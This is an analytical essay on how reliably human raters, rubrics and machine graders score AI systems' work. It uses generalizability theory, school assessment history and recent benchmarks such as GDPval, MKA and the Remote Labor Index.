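The October summary by Hong and colleagues doesn't estimate grading error or give the number of people who graded each piece of work. That round also allowed only one attempt per task, so a poor result could reflect a real weakness or an unlucky run, which is the problem Cronbach identified. Epoch AI is more careful with benchmarks that a program can score. It runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond and publishes standard errors. The repeats were useful for an earlier Claude model, which averaged 55% over 16 runs, with a standard error of 3 points, after its developer had reported 65%.

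The 17-point gap is large, but it could still be partly luck. If the November comparison used 11 tasks, as October's did, the gap would be statistically significant at the usual 95% level only if the difference between the two systems' scores on each task had a standard deviation below about 25 points. Anyone with the scores for each task could check this. The calculation would account for luck in the choice of tasks, the attempts and the grading, but not for a grader's general preference for one system's style.

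Even if the gap is real, the method of grading may not have caused it, because the index and the work tasks also cover different subjects. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found that the October pair had similar index totals even though Astra led in mathematics and Fable 5.1 led in software engineering. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked the November models in the opposite order, with GPT-6.2 Astra first, on another set of 206 professional tasks in fields such as chip design, law and finance. Realistic tasks therefore don't always favor Fable 5.2, and the choice of tasks probably explains some of Epoch's result.

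A fair comparison of methods would apply both to the same work, as when the students' work was scored by observation and from their notebooks. METR's *Research Update* (2025) scored agents' work on 18 software tasks both with automated tests and by manual review against a rubric. Epoch could do the same for parts of its tasks that have definite answers, such as the numbers in a data tool, by checking them with a program and comparing the results with its graders' scores.

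## Error from the choice of raters

If Epoch's graders did prefer one system's style, the preference would affect that system's scores on every task, so adding tasks wouldn't remove it. School researchers found little of this kind of error. When Shavelson and colleagues tested students in both May and October, the two raters' average scores were 4.48 and 4.44 out of six. Raters added so little error in all five data sets that one trained rater seemed to be enough. In some AI studies, however, raters caused far more variation than the systems under test. Training and detailed scoring rules probably explain much of the difference. The Navy and Marine Corps examiners, for example, marked each step of a task right or wrong, while AI evaluators often ask for an overall impression on a five-point scale.

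### Three raters and eight systems

In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) audited their own benchmark, in which eight AI models summed up the emotion of a sentence in one to five emojis. Three fluent Bangla speakers scored the results for 290 Bangla sentences from 1 to 5 for how well the emojis captured the emotion. Every rater scored every system on every sentence, a crossed design that produced 6,960 ratings.

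The raters differed greatly in severity, with average scores of 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31. Differences in severity alone can't change the ranking, because each rater scored all eight systems. But the raters also preferred different systems, as the mean squares from the analysis of variance show.

| Source of variation | Mean square |
|---|---|
| Systems | 11.85 |
| Systems × raters | 20.25 |
| Residual | 0.64 |

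A researcher tests whether the systems really differ by dividing their mean square by one that represents chance variation. The result, F, should be around 1 if they don't. Dividing by the residual mean square gives an F of 18.62, which would almost never happen by chance. But dividing by the systems × raters mean square gives only 0.59, and chance would produce a value at least that large 76% of the time.

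The first test treats the three raters as a fixed facet, so its result applies only to their tastes. The second treats them as a random facet, standing in for other Bangla speakers. Even if Bangla speakers as a whole liked all eight systems equally, the tastes of any three people would raise some systems' scores and lower others'. The systems × raters mean square measures the size of that effect, and the actual differences between the systems were smaller than the effect alone would be expected to produce.

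The second test suits a public benchmark, because its readers want to know which system Bangla speakers in general would prefer. The first would suit a publisher whose three editors approve every page, because only their preferences would matter.

According to Sadab and Sakhawat, most language researchers in effect use the first test, because they average the panel's scores and then check whether the differences are consistent across sentences. With that test, 19 of the 28 comparisons between pairs of systems were statistically significant, but none were when the test treated the three raters as a sample. All three raters agreed on the better system in only five of the 28 pairs.

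This result doesn't prove that the systems are equally good, because a test with three raters has little power. The systems' average scores would have had to be more than twice as far apart to reach significance. The raters were also university-educated and similar in age, so the study can't show how much a more varied panel would disagree.

As the second test suggests, the ranking depended heavily on which raters were included. Gemma-3-27B came first with all three raters and stayed first when the second rater was dropped. Claude-3-Haiku came first without the first rater, and Mistral-Large came first without the third. The paper's abstract is therefore wrong to say that dropping any rater changes the winner. Claude-3-Haiku, which came third with all three raters, ranged from first to last depending on which rater was dropped.

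Scoring more sentences would barely have helped, because the study's generalizability coefficient was 0.34 and would level off at about 0.35 with three raters. Sadab and Sakhawat estimate that a coefficient of 0.80 would take 27 raters. Even 27 is probably too few, because the calculation treats the whole spread between the systems' averages as real. The variance of those averages was about 0.014, but if the systems were equally good, the raters' differing tastes would still produce a variance of about 0.023 on average. The standard estimate of the real variance between systems is therefore negative. If researchers set it to zero, as they usually do, no number of raters would be enough, because there would be no real differences to find.

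### A preference for more emojis

Systems that used more emojis scored higher, and emoji count accounted for 79% of the variance between the systems' average scores. Each extra emoji was worth about 0.16 points, while the best and worst systems were only 0.34 points apart. The panel's apparent preference for emojis came mostly from the third rater, who gave about 0.33 points more per emoji. The first rater gave 0.09 more, and the second showed no clear preference.

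To remove the effect of length, Sadab and Sakhawat compared systems only on sentences for which the systems had produced the same number of emojis. Gemini-2.0-Flash rose from sixth to first in these 2,599 comparisons. Gemma-3-27B fell only from first to second, and the new order was almost unrelated to the old one, not the reversal that Sadab and Sakhawat describe. Matching for length may also remove a real advantage, since a fifth emoji could sometimes capture a feeling that the first four missed.

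They also propose an automated score that measures how well a simple classifier can recover a sentence's emotion from the emojis. The score barely changes between runs and avoids the problem of choosing raters. But a system can score well by using emojis consistently, even if people find them inappropriate, so the score, though more reliable, may be less valid.

### More raters or more items

An evaluator who can afford 1,000 ratings could collect one for each of 1,000 items or 20 for each of 50 items. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, studied this choice by simulation. They started from data sets in which several people had labeled the same comments or conversations, for example as toxic or safe. They simulated one model whose labels followed the same pattern as people's and another whose labels had added noise, and calculated how many ratings it would take to detect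 that the second was worse.

The best split between the number of items and the number of raters per item depended on how the models were scored. One or two raters per item usually worked best for comparing majority labels, while comparing the full spread of opinion usually took dozens or more. For toxic comments, 1,000 ratings were enough to compare the full spread, with 120 raters per comment. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024), an earlier simulation with numerical ratings, also found that the best split depended on the measure. On one measure, a test with 1,000 items needed at least 25 raters per item.

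Based on these results, Korn and Welty (2026) advise in *Building better AI benchmarks* that evaluators who care only about the majority view should add items. They say that those who want to capture the range of opinion, which may reflect people's values as well as their mistakes, will often need more than ten raters per item instead of the usual one to five.

Both simulations treated every rating as coming from a new person. In practice, one person rates many items and brings the same habits to all of them. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, corrected this by resampling real raters. In one data set, the same 123 people had rated all 350 chatbot conversations for safety. The simulation drew conversations and raters at random, and used the same raters for every conversation. In another data set, people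 had rated social media comments in batches of 20, so the simulation drew batches first, then comments and raters within them. For comparison, they also ran a version that drew new raters for each item.

The table shows the smallest number of ratings that detected a weaker model when 20% of its responses had been changed at random. The best number of raters per item is in parentheses.

| Data | What the measure compares | New raters for each item | Same raters across items |
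|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot conversations | Majority labels | 25,000 (20) | Not detected with 50,000 |
| Chatbot conversations | Full spread of labels | 1,000 (80) | 2,500 (100) |
| Social media comments | Majority labels | 1,000 (1) | 5,000 (1) |
| Social media comments | Full spread of labels | 1,000 (8) | 2,500 (10) |

Accounting for raters' habits increased the number of ratings needed in every row. The ratios are rough, because the simulation tested only a few budgets and had to reuse the same people to create large panels. Pandita and colleagues recommend that evaluators consider more raters per item and use measures that reflect the full spread of opinion.

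This advice is risky for comparisons of AI systems on open-ended work. With 120 raters per comment, 1,000 ratings cover only about eight comments. Eight were enough in the simulation because the noise made the second model worse to the same degree on every item. Real systems have different strengths and weaknesses, so results on eight tasks would be weak evidence of how they compare on others. The simulated models also only assigned labels, which were scored against people's ratings, so the results may not apply when raters judge a report or a picture.

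Evidence from machine translation, which is closer to open-ended evaluation, supports rating more items over using more raters per item. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) had professional translators mark errors in the output of 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese systems, with three translators checking each document. They then simulated smaller evaluations from these ratings and measured how often a repeat evaluation kept the same order for every pair of systems that had differed significantly in the first. For a fixed number of ratings, one translator per document gave more stable rankings than two translators on half as many documents.

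When the same translator graded every system's version of a document, the English–German rankings were about twice as likely to replicate as when translators received a random mix. Riley and colleagues caution that their raters were experts who knew the task well, so the results may not apply to untrained raters.

A study can assign one rater to each item and still use many raters, as the translation study did with six or seven per language. With the same 6,960 ratings, the emoji study could have had 30 raters each score all eight systems on a different set of 29 sentences. That would have cut the error from raters' tastes to a tenth and tripled the number of sentences, though 30 fluent Bangla speakers would have been harder to find than three.

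### Using a pilot to choose the number of raters

Evaluators who need a reliable score for each response have to collect several ratings of it. *PainterBench* (Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender, 2026) used a small pilot to decide how many to collect. In this benchmark, 14 AI models turn a starting shape into an original drawing, and untrained people rate each drawing's creativity and recognizability from 1 to 5.

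They wanted each drawing's average rating to have a reliability of at least 0.75. Solving the Spearman-Brown formula for the number of raters, $k$, gives

$$k = \left\lceil \frac{3(1-\rho_1)}{\rho_1} \right\rceil$$

where $\rho_1$ is the reliability of a single rating and the brackets mean rounding up. For a target of 0.80, the 3 becomes a 4.

In a pilot with 30 drawings, $\rho_1$ was 0.33 for creativity and 0.42 for recognizability, which would require 7 and 5 raters. But 30 drawings give only a rough estimate, so Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender used the lower ends of the plausible ranges, 0.21 and 0.29. Those values require 12 and 8 raters, and the researchers collected 12 ratings for both questions. They had set a limit of 25 in case the pilot showed that more were needed.

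In the full study, the average of 12 creativity ratings had a reliability of 0.80, compared with the 0.85 that the pilot's central estimate implied. A reliability of 0.80 for 12 ratings corresponds to about 0.25 for a single rating, so seven raters would have reached only about 0.70 and missed the target. The 0.80 also excludes differences in severity between raters, which the pilot counted as error, so a comparable figure would probably be lower still.

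The rule applies to scores for single drawings and doesn't show whether the ranking of the models is reliable. Each person rated only 30 of the 3,000 drawings, which implies about 1,200 raters, so individual tastes probably had little effect on the ranking. The choice of tasks could matter more, because each model made its 150 drawings from only 30 starting shapes, and another 30 might have suited different models.

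A large panel can still share a bias, such as a preference for busy drawings, but these raters don't seem to have rewarded busyness for its own sake. Across all the drawings, the correlation between the number of drawing operations and the creativity rating was 0.53, but among drawings by the same model it averaged only 0.06. The models that drew more also got higher ratings, perhaps because they had better ideas.

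### Crowd-vote leaderboards

Chatbot Arena, the best-known crowd-vote leaderboard, takes this approach much further. Visitors to its website type any prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical model then converts the votes into a strength score for each AI model. The larger the gap between two models' scores, the more likely the higher-scoring model is to win a vote between them.

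With so many voters, one person's tastes hardly matter, and because each voter judges both answers, differences in severity cancel out. The prompts are also far more varied than 290 sentences or 30 shapes. But the voters and prompts are a random sample only of the site's own use. Suppose that 70% of programmers prefer system A, while 60% of people who want everyday advice prefer system B. If programmers cast 30% of the votes, A wins 49% of all votes and ranks second. If they cast half, A wins 55% and ranks first. With a million votes, either result would look certain, even though the two differ only because of who visited the site.

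Voters who write their own prompts have an advantage over hired raters because they know what they wanted. But they may not know whether the answer is correct, especially if they asked in order to find out. A confident wrong answer could then win the vote, and adding voters with the same gap in their knowledge wouldn't correct the error. A larger group would have diluted the third emoji rater's unusual taste for length, but the ranking would still reflect any preference for length that voters had on average.

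The votes are also hard to analyze because each voter brings a different prompt. When two voters disagree, the cause could be their tastes or their prompts, and there is no way to tell which from the votes alone. A leaderboard's operators could separate the two by asking some visitors to judge the same pairs of answers to the same prompts. This would be a small crossed study like the one with the emojis, but with hundreds of raters instead of three.

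## How rubrics, training and machine graders change agreement

Adding raters averages out their disagreements, but evaluators can also prevent many disagreements before scoring starts. School programs did this by giving all students the same tasks, scoring specific steps, showing raters sample responses with agreed scores, and training and testing the raters. During scoring, they used second scores and repeated checks to catch problems. Vermont chose not to use common tasks, which made most of the other measures harder.

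### Common tasks and scored steps

When everyone is given the same task, test developers can decide in advance what counts as good work. In *Development of Performance Assessments in Science*, Solano-Flores and Shavelson (1997) sort science tasks into types and score each type differently. Paper Towels is a comparison task, so raters score the procedure. If a student doesn't soak one of the towels completely, the experiment is flawed even if the answer is right. In Electric Mysteries, raters score the evidence the student gathered about what was in each box.

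Students still answer in unexpected ways. In "Bubbles", where students find out which of three soapy solutions makes the longest-lasting bubbles, some wrote conflicting results in different parts of their notebooks, and others put important information in the wrong place. Two careful raters could easily score such answers differently, so the researchers wrote detailed rules for these cases and taught them in training. They tried each test on one or two students, then on 15 to 20, and revised the task, the notebook and the scoring until raters could easily score every response.

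Vermont's raters couldn't have had rules like these, because nobody knew which tasks the next portfolio would contain. Koretz and colleagues suggested that the state define the types of writing task more conventionally and use simpler rubrics, perhaps a separate one for each genre. *The Reliability of Mathematics Portfolio Scores* (Klein, 1995) reported that the quality of work often varied greatly within one portfolio, which left no single level for a score to describe.

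### Sample responses, training and checks

Sample responses with agreed scores, often called anchors or benchmarks, show raters what each score looks like, but they work only if raters accept those scores. According to Berger, Vermont's teachers disagreed with the experts' scores on the samples more often than they agreed. The state also tried "line pieces", samples near the boundary between two scores. An opinion article in Education Week (1998) objected that raters who confused two of the rubric's categories of error wouldn't be able to tell the mildest of one from the worst of the other. The objection seems right, because borderline samples help raters who share an idea of quality but place the boundary between scores differently, and Vermont's raters often interpreted the criteria themselves differently.

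The evidence for rater training is weaker than its popularity suggests. *Improving Reliability in Assessing Integrative Learning Using Rubrics* (2023) points out that much of the literature on one family of college rubrics recommends group training without evidence that it makes scores more reliable. Vermont's mathematics scores became more reliable after the state trained raters together at one site, but Koretz and colleagues note that the state changed the program in many ways that year, so training may not explain all of the improvement.

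A qualifying test, like the one the New Standards Project used, can raise agreement even if training doesn't change how anyone scores, because it excludes raters who don't match the agreed scores. It also excludes raters who are right when the agreed scores are wrong. Solano-Flores and Shavelson describe a choice between two scoring systems, one with slightly better agreement and the other easier to learn, and argue that the small gain may not justify much more training. That makes sense for science tests, where the choice of task causes far more error than the choice of rater.

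Having a second rater score the same responses reveals disagreement, and averaging the two sets of scores reduces error. But this can miss drift, a gradual change in raters' standards, if the raters become more lenient together. Evaluators can catch drift by giving raters responses with known scores at regular intervals, as Vermont did twice a day in its second year.

### Agreement in AI evaluations

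AI evaluations range from overall verdicts on finished work to long lists of factual checks, and agreement varies just as widely.

For OpenAI's *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals from 44 occupations write tasks based on their own work. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation ranked unlabeled work by AI models and a human professional. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on appearance and GPT-5 on accuracy, so two experts could notice the same strengths and still prefer different work.

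To measure agreement, Patwardhan and colleagues gave each verdict a value $H$ of 1 if the expert preferred the AI's work, 0 if the expert preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement between two experts is

$$1 - |H_1 - H_2|$$

and it averaged 70.8%. Under this formula, two experts who gave the same mix of verdicts at random would agree at least 50% of the time. The real experts therefore covered at most about 42% of the distance from chance to perfect agreement. Patwardhan and colleagues say that kappa and Krippendorff's alpha are less suitable because the verdicts have three ordered levels, but alpha can handle ordered levels.

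Google DeepMind's MKA is at the other end. It is a benchmark of 200 professional tasks that involve visual material such as blueprints, maps and medical scans. An expert wrote a rubric for each task, with an average of 71 criteria that specify details such as the correct value and how far an answer may differ from it. In *MKA*, Singh, Yogin and colleagues (2026) had three experts apply these rubrics to one piece of AI work for each of 50 tasks. Pairs of experts gave the same pass-or-fail verdict on 99.8% of criteria. Chance alone would have produced agreement of about 58%.

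A third benchmark, described in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026), tested AI models on questions from business school case studies. To check the automated scoring, three trained expert annotators each wrote their own rubric and graded the same ten answers. All three could read the instructor's solution, but only 46.7% of the pairs of scores were within ten percentage points of each other. On one answer, the scores ranged from 0% to 100%.

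The last two results differ partly because of what each study held constant. The MKA experts all used one author's rubric, while the business study let the author vary. In generalizability theory, the MKA author was a fixed facet. The 99.8% figure therefore shows that other experts would reach the same verdicts with the same rubric, but not that another author's rubric would have produced a similar score. A second expert reviewed every MKA task, which probably helps, but measuring how much would require a second set of rubrics. The 99.8% figure also comes from the more heavily weighted criteria, and Singh and colleagues warn that agreement on minor formatting checks could differ.

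OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) uses rubrics that physicians wrote for 5,000 health conversations. Some criteria are factual, while others depend on clinical judgment, such as whether a reply expresses the right amount of uncertainty. Physicians applying the same written criterion often disagreed about whether a reply met it. A shared rubric therefore isn't enough for near-perfect agreement if its criteria leave room for judgment.

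The Remote Labor Index uses overall verdicts. Each project is a real freelance job with a client's brief and a paid professional's finished work. Human evaluators decide whether the AI's version is at least as good as the professional's, and the score is the percentage of projects where it is. The best system scored 2.5% when the benchmark appeared in 2025. The Center for AI Safety later reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

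This progress makes agreement figures harder to compare over time. Two evaluators who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree 95% of the time, but only about 52% of the time if they each accepted 41.3%. Agreement could therefore fall as systems improve, even if the evaluators were just as careful. Patwardhan and colleagues found the highest agreement for the weakest models. They attribute this to these models' work being easier to tell from a professional's, but chance agreement probably explains part of it.

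### Whether high agreement narrows the test

These results suggest an argument against rubrics like MKA's:

1. Raters agree most about criteria that they can check against a fact.
2. No list of facts written in advance covers everything that makes work good, such as whether a recommendation is wise.
3. Evaluators who want high agreement will therefore favor the criteria that raters can check and neglect the rest.
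4. So as agreement rises, the score covers less of what a client cares about.

Comparing GDPval with MKA doesn't prove the first premise, though it is plausible. GDPval's figure measures agreement on one overall verdict about two pieces of work, while MKA's measures agreement on single criteria. The tasks and experts also differed.

The second premise has better support. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their rubrics generally don't penalize false or irrelevant statements outside the checklist. An answer could therefore meet every criterion, include disastrous advice, and still score 100%.

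GDPval provides a rough test of the third premise, because experts have judged work on its tasks as a whole and a machine has since scored such work by rubric. In the original study, GPT-5 lost to human professionals mainly because of formatting errors. Patwardhan and colleagues then prompted it to check its work more thoroughly, including by looking at images of its own pages, and its win rate with the experts rose by five percentage points. Singh and colleagues later scored Gemini 4 Carbon's GDPval work against expert-written rubrics, with and without its tool for viewing images. It scored 88.1% with the tool and 88.2% without it.

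Singh and colleagues conclude that GDPval's tasks don't depend on vision, because the important information is in text and spreadsheets. But the rubrics may also have given little weight to the work's appearance, which the experts had cared about. The two experiments can't settle this, because they used different models and the prompt changed more than page layout.

Defenders of detailed rubrics can reply that vague criteria aren't more valid. Vermont's writing criteria left plenty of room for judgment, so the scores depended heavily on who gave them. A precise criterion can also measure something important. The rule about soaking every paper towel, for example, is easy to check and tests whether a student understands what makes a comparison fair.

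A reliable checklist can measure a report's overall quality better than an expert's overall verdict, even if the checklist ignores half of what matters. In classical test theory, a score's correlation with anything else can't exceed the square root of the score's reliability. Suppose that facts a rater can check account for half the variance in the overall quality of some reports, and the other half is unrelated to them. A perfectly reliable checklist of those facts would have a correlation of $\sqrt{0.5}$, or 0.71, with overall quality. An expert's overall verdict with a reliability of 0.4 would have a correlation of at most $\sqrt{0.4}$, or 0.63.

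But three such experts would do better than the checklist. By the Spearman-Brown formula, their average score would have a reliability of 0.67 and a correlation with quality of up to 0.82. Adding more raters who use the checklist would gain nothing, because raters using it already agree. The argument against narrow rubrics is therefore most convincing when evaluators can afford several experts for each piece of work, and when those experts don't share a bias.

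### How well machine graders match experts

Expert grading is slow and expensive, so all three benchmarks in the table also use a machine grader. The table compares how closely experts agreed with one another and with the machine.

| Benchmark | Measure | Between experts | Machine and experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Agreement on which work is better | 70.8% | 65.7% |
| Business cases | Scores within ten percentage points | 46.7% | 40% |
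| MKA | Same verdict on a criterion | 99.8% | 96.2% |

Percent agreement understates the importance of the gaps. If chance agreement in GDPval is about 50%, the machine's agreement with experts beyond chance was about a quarter lower than the experts' agreement with one another. In MKA, the machine disagreed with experts on 3.8% of criteria, compared with 0.2% among the experts themselves.

A machine grader can match the level of agreement among humans and still be unreliable if that level is low. In HealthBench, OpenAI's grader agreed with physicians about as well as the physicians agreed with one another. That makes it a reasonable substitute for one physician, but a single physician's verdict was not very dependable.

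The kinds of errors matter as well as their number. MKA's grader passed 7.1% of the criteria that the experts failed, and failed 2.1% of those the experts passed. Some of its false passes came from crediting a correct value in the work when the final answer was different. If these error rates were the same for every system, a true gap of 10 points between two systems would shrink to about 9, but their ranking would not change. If the grader were more lenient with one system's style, the ranking could change, because the top three systems in MKA are only about two points apart overall.

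Machine graders may be lenient toward work by related models. GDPval's GPT-5-based grader agreed less with experts on work by OpenAI's more capable models, and Patwardhan and colleagues connect this to evidence that models often favor their own responses. Singh and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna as MKA's grader and saw no sign of favoritism, because GPT-6 Astra came last among the four systems. That is weak evidence, since Astra might have scored even lower with an impartial grader. A better check would compare how often the grader wrongly passed each company's work in the 50 tasks that experts also graded.

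Some work is also hard for a machine to inspect. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded 12 of the 220 GDPval tasks from automated grading. Their grader had no internet access, could run only one programming language, and handled sounds other than speech poorly.

The Center for AI Safety built a more capable grader for the Remote Labor Index, one that opened files in real applications and inspected them as a client would. The developers adjusted its threshold for accepting work so that its acceptance rate for four earlier systems matched the human rate of about 3.3%. When they then tried it on two newer systems, it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for human evaluators, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%.

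The Center for AI Safety's explanation is that grading these projects requires the same computer skills that AI agents lack when they do the work. A grader that can't operate the software reliably would see GPT-5.5's attractive picture of a bathroom but not the crude 3D model behind it. This also helps explain why the threshold stopped working. Earlier systems' work often looked bad enough to reject after a superficial inspection, but newer systems can produce work that looks good and has less obvious faults.

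The grader still ranked the systems in nearly the right order, so it can help track relative progress. But a grader validated on last year's systems may not score this year's accurately. Evaluators need to repeat the comparison with human experts when the systems change, much as schools check raters for drift.

### Why several machine graders may count as one

A panel of machine graders will match people better than a single grader only if the graders make different mistakes. Evaluators often assume a panel will do better because one grader matches people fairly well, but agreement with human scores doesn't by itself show whether the graders' mistakes differ. Suppose three graders each match the experts on 90% of responses. If their errors are independent, a majority vote will be wrong on only 2.8% of responses. If they all make the same errors, it will be wrong on 10%.

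More generally, if each grader's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and the errors of any two graders have a correlation of $\rho$, the error variance of an average over $k$ graders is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

Averaging the scores of nine graders would cut the error variance to a ninth if their errors were independent. If their errors had a correlation of 0.6, the variance would fall only to 64%, and no number of graders could get it below 60%. Two graders of the same quality with independent errors would cut it to 50%.

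Running the same model 100 times as a grader averages out random variation in its scores, but not the model's preferences and blind spots. The runs may agree almost perfectly even if their scores are wrong.

Grading with models from different companies helps if the models make different errors. Patel and colleagues had small models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI grade the same answers from three systems. Although the three graders put the systems in the same order on only 35% of individual questions, their overall rankings were identical. But all three used the same rubrics and reference solutions, so they would share any errors in those, and they may share other errors because they learned from similar text.

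In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025), two trained people and seven AI models scored 120 pieces of writing by 30 students of Chinese. Each student wrote two stories based on pictures and replied to two emails. With two tasks of each type and two raters, the generalizability coefficient was 0.81 for people and 0.71 for AI models.

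Song and colleagues also found that correlations between raters overstated reliability, as Brennan had warned. On a single email task, the correlation between two AI raters was 0.65, but the reliability coefficient for one AI rater and one email task was 0.29. For human raters, the figures were 0.85 and 0.54.

A panel of one person and two AI models gave more reliable scores than a panel of three AI models. On the email tasks, however, adding a second AI model to a panel of one person and one AI model made the scores less reliable. The panel's score was a simple average, so the extra model reduced the person's share of it from a half to a third. Evaluators could avoid this by giving the person's score a fixed weight.

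The study included only 30 students, and its newest AI models date from around 2024, so the exact gap between people and machines is out of date. Analyzing AI raters on their own has a more lasting problem, because a mistake that all the models share looks like a real difference between students. If every model overrated students who used formal vocabulary, for example, the coefficient would go up. The 0.71 may therefore overstate how well the AI raters measured writing ability.

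*Knowledge without Wisdom* looks for mistakes that AI models share by comparing their ratings with those of trained observers and with estimates of how much each teacher's students had learned. Sixteen models rated the quality of teaching in transcripts of elementary school mathematics lessons. Their ratings resembled one another more than they resembled the observers' ratings. When Hardy and Kim kept only the ratings on which three models agreed unanimously, the match with student learning often got worse. Unanimity seems to have picked out errors that the models had in common, although it would normally reassure an evaluator.

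Hardy and Kim also divided up the variance in the size of the models' errors, measured against student learning. The choice of model alone accounted for about 7%, the choice of prompt for 2%, and particular pairings of model and prompt for another 2%. They conclude that switching models or prompts is unlikely to fix the problem. That is fair if it means that no model was reliably much better than the rest. But two of the largest components, at 19% and 14%, also involve the model. One reflects errors that depended on the combination of model, lesson and rating item, and the other reflects errors that depended on the combination of model, lesson and prompt. The choice of model could therefore make a large but unpredictable difference to the rating of a single lesson.

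This breakdown is weaker evidence of shared errors than the unanimous panels are. But a second version, which accounted for whether each rating was too high or too low, suggests that models often erred in the same direction on the same lesson and item. Hardy and Kim suspect that similar training data is the cause. Another possible cause is that the models all lacked the same information, since they read only transcripts while the observers watched videos. The estimates of student learning are noisy and describe a teacher's whole year, not a single lesson.

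### Testing whether a machine can replace a rater

Evaluators still have to decide whether a particular grader is good enough for a particular job. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, propose a statistical test for this. It starts with items that at least three people have labeled. For each item, it draws three human labels, replaces one at random with the machine's label, and measures how much the agreement on the whole set changes. It then repeats this with many random samples of the items. The machine passes if the following holds in at least about 95% of the samples:

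$$R_{\text{mixed}} - R_{\text{human}} + 0.1\,(1 - R_{\text{human}}) > 0$$

Here $R_{\text{human}}$ is Krippendorff's alpha for the three people and $R_{\text{mixed}}$ is alpha after the replacement. The last term allows disagreement to rise by up to 10%. If the human alpha is 0.60, the mixed panel's alpha can fall to 0.56.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 AI models on 20 data sets of text, images, audio and video. With their standard prompt, the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and data set. The number rose to 95 when they counted each model's best prompt, although trying several prompts gives a poor grader more chances to pass by luck. Results depended heavily on the task. Every model passed on one data set. On another, where the human alpha was 0.90, replacing one person with even the best model lowered it to 0.61.

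The test worked well on photographs whose correct labels the researchers knew. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

The test works less well when people hardly agree, because the permitted loss grows with human disagreement. In simulations, even random labels could pass once the human alpha fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only if the human alpha is at least 0.2. Most of their data sets in which people chose between AI-generated outputs had a lower alpha, so the test may be of little help for the open-ended judgments that evaluators would most like to automate.

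A pass doesn't justify replacing all three human graders, because the mixed panel still includes two of them. Three copies of the same model could agree perfectly whatever the quality of their labels. Omar and colleagues also acknowledge that no test based on human labels can detect a bias that people and the machine share. If experts and an AI grader both overrate long reports, replacing an expert with the grader won't lower agreement, and the grader will pass.

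## Disagreement that is not error

Some disagreement among human raters is noise, but some is evidence about the work, the rubric or the raters, and averaging the scores hides that evidence. Omar and colleagues' test treats disagreement among people as noise and allows a machine grader to add a little more.

Suppose an AI-written report gives a company's revenue as $4.2 billion, while the accounts it cites show $2.4 billion. One rater marks the figure wrong and another marks it right. The second rater has made a mistake and will correct it after checking the accounts again.

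Suppose a rubric requires an AI-written summary to be "concise", and the summary takes two pages to cover a 200-page document. One rater compares it with the document and passes it. Another compares it with the half-page summaries that managers usually read, and fails it. Both raters are careful, but they disagree because the criterion doesn't specify what to compare the summary's length with.

Other disagreements arise because raters have different knowledge or values. For example, a chatbot recommends St John's wort to a user who is on the contraceptive pill. Most raters find the reply helpful, but a pharmacist marks it unsafe because the herb can make the pill less effective. Another user wants to tell their religious parents that they have lost their faith, and the chatbot suggests waiting until they are financially independent. Two raters both understand this reply, but one considers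 it sensible caution and the other considers it advice to deceive one's family.

Averaging the raters' scores suits only the slip, where one rater misread a number, because the others are unlikely to make the same mistake. The disagreement over "concise" calls for a definition of the word. The pharmacist's verdict should override the other raters' verdicts, however many there are. A larger panel would measure how opinion divides on the advice about religion but wouldn't show which side is right.

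### Moss's argument for discussion

Pamela Moss, an education researcher, proposed a different way to handle disagreement in the 1994 article *Can There Be Validity Without Reliability?* The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The parts of a complex performance explain one another. A lesson plan may look weak until the reader learns what the class had done the week before.
2. Conventional scoring keeps this knowledge from raters. They often score each part separately, know little about the person or the setting, and don't talk to one another.
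3. Readers who know the setting and study all the evidence can interpret each part in light of the rest. If they disagree, they have to defend their interpretations to one another.
4. A judgment that survives this debate can therefore be better founded than an average of independent scores, even if independent raters would not have agreed.

*Theory Under Construction*, a chapter on the theory of writing assessment, notes that Moss compared this process to how universities make hiring and tenure decisions. Moss wanted people to stop treating agreement between independent raters as the only way to justify a judgment, but did not want to abolish reliability.

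The first two premises are convincing for work like a teaching portfolio. The third is less certain, because people can defend an interpretation well and still be wrong. The comparison with hiring doesn't help much. Universities trust hiring committees, but they almost never have two committees consider the same candidates separately, so they don't learn how often the committees would disagree.

In *The use of qualitative research criteria for portfolio assessment*, Driessen, van der Vleuten and colleagues (2005) judged a portfolio system by the standards of qualitative research instead of by its reliability. They feared that stricter criteria would make raters agree more but destroy the flexibility that made portfolios worth using. In *Validity and reliability in educational assessment and testing*, Matters, Pitman and O'Brien (1998) wanted to keep standardized methods but give judgment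 in context a larger role.

The psychometrician Robert Mislevy responded to the question in Moss's title with *Can There Be Reliability Without "Reliability"?* (1994). He argued that validity is possible without reliability if "reliability" means only particular statistics, such as correlations between raters, but not if it means that the evidence is credible enough for the conclusion. Someone who accepts weak or misleading evidence might still reach the right conclusion, but only by coincidence. The exchange continued in 2004, when the *Journal of Educational and Behavioral Statistics* published a paper by Mislevy under the same title, followed directly by Moss's *The Meaning and Consequences of "Reliability"*.

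Mislevy's distinction seems right, so Moss still has to show that a verdict a panel reaches through debate is credible. The consensus may reflect the opinion of one confident or senior member, and a different panel, equally expert and thorough, might have reached a different consensus.

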